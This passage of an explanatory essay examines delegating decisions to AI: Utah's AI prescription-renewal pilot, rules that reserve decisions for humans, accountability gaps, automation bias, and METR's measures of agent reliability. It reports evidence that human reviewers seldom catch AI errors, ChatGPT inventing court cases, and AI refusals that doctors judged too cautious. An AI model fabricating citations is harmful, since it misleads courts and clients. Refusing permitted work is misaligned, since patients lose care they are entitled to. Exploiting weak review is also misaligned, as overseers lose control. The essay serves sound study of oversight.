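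Under the contract, the state's licensing division won't take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. It also won't discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never spoken to the patient. The state waived only its own power to enforce these rules, so injured patients can still sue.

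Human review shrinks in three phases. Doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after it reaches the pharmacy for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic may plan a lighter middle phase, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases.

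In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about the AI acting without a doctor's approval.

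Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

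These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the AI could safely work alone. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it never asked about.

The sample is also too small to reliably reveal rare but serious harm. Suppose the AI makes a seriously harmful renewal for one patient in 1,000. There is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients would be harmed, and a 29% chance that none of the first 1,250 would. If Doctronic then served 100,000 patients, about 100 would be harmed, and doctors sampling 5% to 10% of renewals would review only about five to ten of those cases.

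Utah has tightened the pilot in response to criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring regular doctor visits for patients on certain blood thinners. Officials considered requiring the AI to consult each patient's full health record but decided only to encourage it. They reasoned that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without the full record, and that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review. They conceded that these comparisons have limits, because recent test results matter most in chronic illness. They also noted that little precise data exists on how carefully doctors review renewals. Without such data, nobody can say whether the AI's error rate is higher or lower than that of doctors.

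The same memorandum addresses a gap in liability. Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting the AI's renewals from the cap. Because a regulator can withdraw permission, it has more power than a single patient to demand such changes from a company.

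The FDA has mostly stayed out of regulating Doctronic's AI. The company's executives treat the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts quoted in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) think it now falls under the FDA's authority. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agency told Politico the matter was outside its purview, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. If the FDA leaves the AI to the states as a kind of doctor, and a state waives the rules for doctors, the AI needs neither device approval nor a licence, which leaves Utah's contract as the only official check on it.

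In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, starting with about 148 drugs, and the state says the programme adds clearer liability terms and outside evaluation (FOX 13, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Expect Fitness will draft physical therapy plans. Unlike Doctronic, which only renews prescriptions, Nolla Health's AI will also be able to prescribe certain acne medicines (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). All three pilots will begin with clinicians closely involved.

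Part of the pressure to loosen the rules comes from a shortage of doctors. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest health systems, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. It is harder to defend letting only doctors decide when patients can't find one. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

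### Legal advice without a lawyer

US states also reserve the practice of law for people with licences. A lawyer may use AI to draft a contract, but a company that sold an AI's legal judgment directly to clients could be practising without a licence. The definition of legal practice varies between states and is often vague.

In the 1990s, a Texas state committee sued the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and other legal forms. A federal court ruled in January 1999 that selling it was unauthorised legal practice. Within months the state legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court threw out the ban. The program could then do the same work as before if it carried that statement.

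Licensing rules restrict people who sell legal services more than people who use AI for their own legal work. People may represent themselves in most American courts, so a tenant can ask a chatbot to write a defence against eviction and file it without a lawyer seeing it. Courts generally require companies to appear through a lawyer. Licensing rules therefore do more to keep a lawyer involved in corporate lawsuits than in evictions, where a tenant with a bad defence could lose their home.

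### Decisions that the law reserves for people

California's legislature has voted to apply this kind of rule to employment. Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers (California State Senate, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). If an AI system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, and the worker could ask to see the data behind it (California State Senate, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). Corroborating a decision should require some evidence besides the AI's verdict, not just a manager's signature.

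Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that it would also have covered hiring and promotion, and that he objected to burdens on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The 2026 bill applies when a worker loses a job, but would not stop an employer from letting AI reject applicants.

Several states already have similar rules for health insurers. California has allowed only doctors and other qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary since January 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually since July 2026. Insurers can still automate approvals under these laws, so reviewers spend their time on the decisions most likely to hurt patients. But state insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than half of American workers who get insurance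 through their jobs.

How much such laws limit the use of AI depends on how much review they require. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. For a doctor paid $180 an hour, 1.2 seconds costs six cents, so a firm can comply with a law that requires only a person's sign-off for almost no money.

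The best-known European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. In practice, this often allows the AI to decide first, with a human available to those who complain.

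In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by passing an AI's answer to another company for formal approval. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed its version in 2025 so that firms can automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards such as human review on request.

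### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, education and medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most of these uses outside regulated products, the maker assesses its own compliance and no official examines the system first, unlike with FDA approval.

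Most of these duties aren't in force yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A European bank that uses AI for loan decisions therefore has 16 more months before the duties apply, though Article 22 and existing banking law still do. If it builds its lending around AI in that time, the rules will have to change an established practice.

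### Whether staged approval earns trust

Supporters of pilots like Utah's can reasonably say that trust should develop gradually. Medical students start under close supervision, and their supervisors step back as the students prove themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to treat AI the same way, giving it minor matters before major ones. Utah began with renewals rather than diagnoses, can cancel the contract at any time, and changed the rules when experts pointed out dangerous drugs. A permanent ban would have produced none of the pilot's evidence, and patients who can't get an appointment also come to harm.

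Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania accepts AI prescribing in principle but wants standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect been "giving something that is not human a medical license". Medical students must pass exams with a known pass mark, but Utah's contract with Doctronic sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors step back. It does list what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. Officials say the AI must first show consistent safety, so they have to decide what is good enough while patients, the company and a stretched health system all want faster service.

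Unlike a student, software can also be changed by its maker after the test. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors thought many of its refusals were too cautious. That may well help patients, but the doctors who reviewed the first 250 would have been checking a more cautious system than the one that later works alone. Utah could deal with this by sending the AI back to full review after every substantial change, but that would lose some of the savings that make the AI worth using.

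## The person who must answer for the decision

Suppose a hospital's AI discharges a patient who then dies at home. The family may receive compensation, but they will probably also want someone to explain the decision, take the blame if it was careless, and change how the hospital works. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, another can question and judge it, and the first may face consequences. An insurer can pay the family but can't answer for the decision in this sense, because it can't give the hospital's reasons or lose a medical licence.

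The need for such a person can slow delegation in two ways. An organisation may refuse to let an AI decide because nobody could fairly answer for the result. Or it may require someone to sign off on each decision, as some laws already do, which adds that person's time to V, the cost of checking.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict roughly what it will do. A programmer who writes every rule has that control, but a machine that learns from experience may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen. Its maker and operator then lack the control needed to hold them responsible, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

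Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that they couldn't predict everything the aircraft would do. The commanding officer didn't order the attack and couldn't have prevented it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths. If firms and governments followed the same principle, they could not delegate serious decisions to unpredictable systems, however cheap those systems were.

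Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that an officer of high enough rank can accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compare this to signing a blank cheque. The officer can't predict each act, but knows that deploying the weapon is a gamble and can refuse.

British banking regulation similarly has required banks since 2016 to name a senior manager who answers for each important part of the business. In 2018, TSB's move to a new IT system went wrong and locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. The fine was for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, not for each software fault.

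This reply mostly closes the gap for ordinary business decisions. An executive can know that a loan system is wrong in 1% of cases, choose to run it anyway, and answer for that choice. The reply works less well if the named person is too junior to refuse, or if no one has measured how often the system fails. Accountability also includes explaining the decision, and an executive who takes the blame for a wrongly refused loan may still be unable to tell the applicant why the AI refused it.

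### What a careful signature costs

There is some evidence that people check an automated system more carefully when they must answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors than the others. But in a similar 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, though pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more often. A firm can easily name someone as responsible, but it has less control over whether that person feels accountable.

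A customer story in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets a coding agent act without his approval in all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he approves each comment himself.

Careful checking is expensive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day:

| Time spent on each decision | Hours of review a day | Reviewers working eight hours |
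|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50 | 6.25 |
| 30 seconds | 8.3 | About 1 |
| 1.2 seconds | 0.33 | One person for 20 minutes |

If each decision would take a person ten minutes without AI, the firm would need about 21 people, so three-minute checks still save most of the labour. The saving disappears if the reviewer has to read the whole file again, because checking then takes as long as deciding. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that rigorous monitoring can make human workers cheaper than AI for high-stakes tasks. In those cases, the need for a responsible person discourages firms from handing decisions to AI, as the sceptics expect.

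This brake weakens as AI improves. If an agent errs in 1% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches every mistake will find ten in 50 hours. If it errs in 0.1%, the same work will find one. At $50 an hour, the cost of catching each mistake rises from $250 to $2,500. A firm that bears all of a $20,000 loss should still pay for the review, but one that expects to bear only a tenth of the loss would spend $2,500 to save $2,000. That firm could stop reviewing, or keep a reviewer who takes a second on each case.

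### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

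Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

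The driver could have watched the road and braked, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Attention fades when someone watches a system that nearly always works, so a company should expect some of its supervisors to be distracted when they need to act. If the public and prosecutors blame only the supervisor, the company has less reason to redesign the job. It may still owe damages for its employee's mistake, but the manager who chose the system avoids blame.

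Blame can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Following the software may still feel safer, because the social worker can point to its advice. Requiring a signature could therefore make people defer to the AI more often.

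### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured one form of it in 1999, again with students on a simulated flying task. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

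Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%, so a hospital that relied on them to correct its AI would have missed more than half of its mistakes.

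ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that matched diagnoses against approved tests and treatments. The denials took about 100 hours in total; at three minutes per claim, they would have taken 15,000. Cigna said that the software did simple sorting, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster. If the rules were so clear that no one needed to read the claims, the doctors' approval added little except a licensed person's name. According to Stanford Law School, patients received a vaguely worded letter and had to appeal.

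Coding agents provide evidence on a much larger scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands and file changes unless they chose another setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

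The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone whose company's data was at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision in August 2026 to make an automated check the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people out but asks for more independent evidence that the automated check resists attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But it responded to poor human review mostly by asking for less of it, so evidence that reviewers fail can lead to more delegation instead of better review.

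Users had been moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

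That is a plausible reading, and it matches the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But an interruption shows only that the user was paying some attention, not that they would have noticed something dangerous. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also found that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. The company used Claude to classify these actions and couldn't see any checks its customers made later.

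METR's president, Chris Painter, warned the Senate in September that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Krishnan reports that Painter also said agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days. A supervisor who can't follow each step may have to judge days of work from the finished result. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about how well safeguards work and about incidents in which agents misbehave. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a named supervisor has any real control.

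### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers should find accountability easier than most other AI users do. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that American lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however they produced it. They can also check it, because anyone with access to legal records can find out whether a case exists. If having to sign their filings can't make lawyers careful, a signature requirement is unlikely to work better for someone supervising thousands of decisions that are hard to verify.

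In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to write a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. The brief cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists this case among court decisions about "hallucinations", false content that an AI presents as real.

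Many lawyers still didn't check AI output after the widely reported *Mata* fine. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in the database for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025, and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. In one case, a law clerk found invented material in a Louisiana lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven quotations that were fabricated or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

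The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, including cases brought by people without lawyers. But Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. If he is right, improving the AI has reduced new cases more than punishing the people who signed the filings, although the punishments may have helped too.

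The latest figures may rise. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed 712 cases at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves about 940 from before 2026, which suggests that more than 200 older cases were added late. The third-quarter count could grow in the same way. Invented citations are also easier to detect than other mistakes, such as an AI's subtle misreading of a real case. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in lawsuits now extend beyond invented citations.

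The database has other limits as evidence about accountability. It counts court decisions, so it misses fake citations that no one noticed, and it includes warnings and some unconfirmed allegations. Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without trouble, so the error rate could have fallen even as cases rose. Vaquill AI found that 587 of the 1,492 US entries involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves, who answer to the court for what they file but have no law licence to lose.

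Penalties may have been too small or too rare to make checking citations worthwhile. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a payment above $1, and the median was $3,000. If checking a brief's citations takes a lawyer two hours at $300 an hour, and skipping the check carries a one-in-twenty chance of a $3,000 fine, the lawyer who skips it saves $600 and expects to lose $150. At the same odds, the largest penalty in the US data, about $110,000, would raise the expected loss to $5,500. Suspension or a damaged reputation could also make checking worthwhile, but the database records a professional sanction in only 116 of those 587 entries.

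### Making oversight work

A firm that can't check every decision can check a sample. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 daily decisions for three minutes each takes two and a half hours a day. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the AI agent makes ten errors a day, and about one appears in the sample every two days. If the error rate doubled, the reviewer would expect to see 20 errors instead of 10 over 20 working days, and the agent would have made about 400 by then. A manager can therefore use sampling to measure how well the system works, but it stops few individual errors.

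Reviewing the most dangerous decisions may be a better use of the same time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter control over actions that no one can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email. In February, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. If the invented agent's decisions were irreversible at the same rate, a person could review all eight irreversible ones each day in 24 minutes. The firm would first need a reliable way to identify them, and a reversible mistake can still do harm before anyone corrects it.

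Another proposal is deliberate friction, which forces reviewers to think before they approve. Htin gives the example of a judge who must write down reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar designs on 199 people, including one that required them to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the AI's explanations. But they gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A firm that wants quick decisions and satisfied staff will be tempted to remove those designs.

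Asking users for approval less often may also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected them because they wanted something different rather than because they had spotted a danger.

The law could also require firms to make oversight possible, not just to have a person present. Htin argues that a deployer should be liable for negligence if it puts someone in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do, and that developers should have to show that people can oversee their systems. The EU AI Act's postponed rules include similar duties, such as requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Htin offers no evidence of how well such duties work,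 and the European rules are too new to have produced any.

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before using an algorithm. One way to test this, suggested by Anthropic's experiment, is to insert known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

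Some reviewers could never pass such a test. Htin points out that a hospital may buy an AI because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see. A doctor who looks at the same scan can't verify the AI's answer, however much time the hospital allows. The hospital could test the AI on past patients whose diagnoses are known and make an executive answer for the decision to use it, but having the doctor sign off on the AI's answer would add nothing.

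## How small errors add up over long tasks

Unreliability is the only one of the five brakes that comes from the AI itself. An agent that gets nearly every step right can still be a bad choice for a long task, because more steps give it more chances to go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

### Multiplying small risks

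Suppose a company asks an agent to close its monthly accounts. The job takes 100 steps, such as matching payments to invoices, converting currencies and posting entries, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the agent has the same chance of error, e, at every step, and a mistake at one step has no effect on the next, its chance of getting through n steps is:

(1 − e)^n

| Steps the agent gets right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
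|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose closing the accounts takes 100 steps, all of which must be right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will close them correctly only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would let it take on a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

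The error rate in the delegation condition, a, is the rate for the whole job, so a small improvement in accuracy at each step can reverse the firm's choice. Suppose an accountant charges $2,000 a month to close the accounts and gets them wrong 3% of the time. An agent charges $50, and wrong accounts cost the firm $20,000. If the agent gets 99.8% of steps right, it spoils 18% of the closings. Its extra errors cost about $3,000 a month on average, more than the $1,950 the firm would save, so the firm keeps the accountant. At 99.9%, the agent spoils 9.5% of the closings and its extra errors cost about $1,300, so the firm delegates. The agent still fails about three times as often as the accountant, but automating such a long job saves more than the extra errors cost.

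### Errors that cluster, and errors that get fixed

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often cluster. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service requests. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of its retail tasks on a single try. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would complete the same task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was 25%, so the model must have completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. A firm can manage this more easily than random failure if it can identify which tasks to keep from the agent.

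When errors cluster, the bad cases also get worse. Khanal and colleagues point out that a confused agent tends to stay confused. If the accounting agent picks up the wrong exchange rate at step 3, it may get every later conversion wrong too.

An agent can also notice a mistake and repair it. If the accounting agent fixes half of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and its chance of closing the accounts correctly rises from 37% to 61%.

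Counting steps is somewhat arbitrary, since converting currencies could count as one step or fifty. Researchers have therefore mostly measured a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR uses time horizons to measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person a day.

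An agent that can manage an eight-hour task may still fail at a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Toby Ord (2025) offered a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent with a 50% chance of completing each eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing both.

Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success then falls like the quantity of a radioactive material, halving with each further stretch of work as long as the 50% horizon, T_50. The horizon at any other success rate p is:

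T_p = T_50 × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should therefore be about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. His curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he had not run a formal statistical comparison.

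A constant hazard would suggest that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The people METR tested seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict about 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the people tested varied in ability, and a mixture of strong and weak workers produces a slower decline in success even if nobody corrects any mistakes.

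### Why short tasks are less reliable than they look

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It adds an exponent, k, that describes how the hazard changes during a task:

T_p = T_50 × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

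For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard implies a higher success rate than a constant hazard on tasks longer than the horizon, and a lower one on shorter tasks. On a task twice as long as its horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On a task a tenth as long as its horizon, it succeeds 84% of the time instead of 93%. Firms that want high reliability will mostly be considering tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon, where the newer, falling-hazard curve predicts a lower success rate.

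The hazard may fall because agents fail early on tasks they can't do, even if they don't become more careful as they work. An agent that can't read a certain file format, for example, will fail near the start of every task that uses it, whether the task takes an hour or a week. The tasks that continue past that point are the ones the agent was already good at. Ord raised this possibility in his earlier paper.

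The difference between the two curves is large for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave it a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. With an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, k comes to about 0.69:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
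| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 4 seconds |

A model that can often do two days' work might therefore be 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person two minutes. But everything below the 80% row is an extrapolation from uncertain inputs. Other published figures put the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would raise k to 0.82 and the 99% horizon to about 5 minutes. The 50% horizon of 16 hours is also only a lower bound. If it were really 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at the table's value, this method would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. A better model would then appear less reliable on short tasks, probably because of a flaw in the method.

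The two horizons also aren't independent, because METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results (METR, 2026). Better performance on very long tasks can therefore lower the estimated 80% horizon. The pair of figures can be misleading, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Fitting k to those two figures gives about 0.48, but Hamilton's fit to the underlying results gave a k close to those of the other models. Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled" by this.

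The choice of curve matters even more. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them. Demonstrating 99% reliability requires a great many attempts and tasks with almost no faults, because an agent can't score 99% on a test in which 2% of the tasks are impossible.

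The measurements are also weaker for longer tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November and warned that progress is becoming harder to measure. In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time in the earlier chart as four months. The two-minute figure remains a rough guess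 after this update, and any such figure will soon be out of date if horizons at every success rate keep growing together.

Hamilton's analysis gives some reason to expect the 99% horizon to grow in step with the 50% horizon. As models improved, the Weibull parameter k hardly changed, and nearly all the progress came from the other parameter, which lowers the hazard throughout a task. If that pattern continues, the 99% horizon would double whenever the 50% horizon does. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos figures, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the trend holds there. He is right that results from a test with a 50% pass mark are weak evidence of dependable performance. The 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as the 50% ones, but 80% is still far below 99%.

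### What repeated tests show

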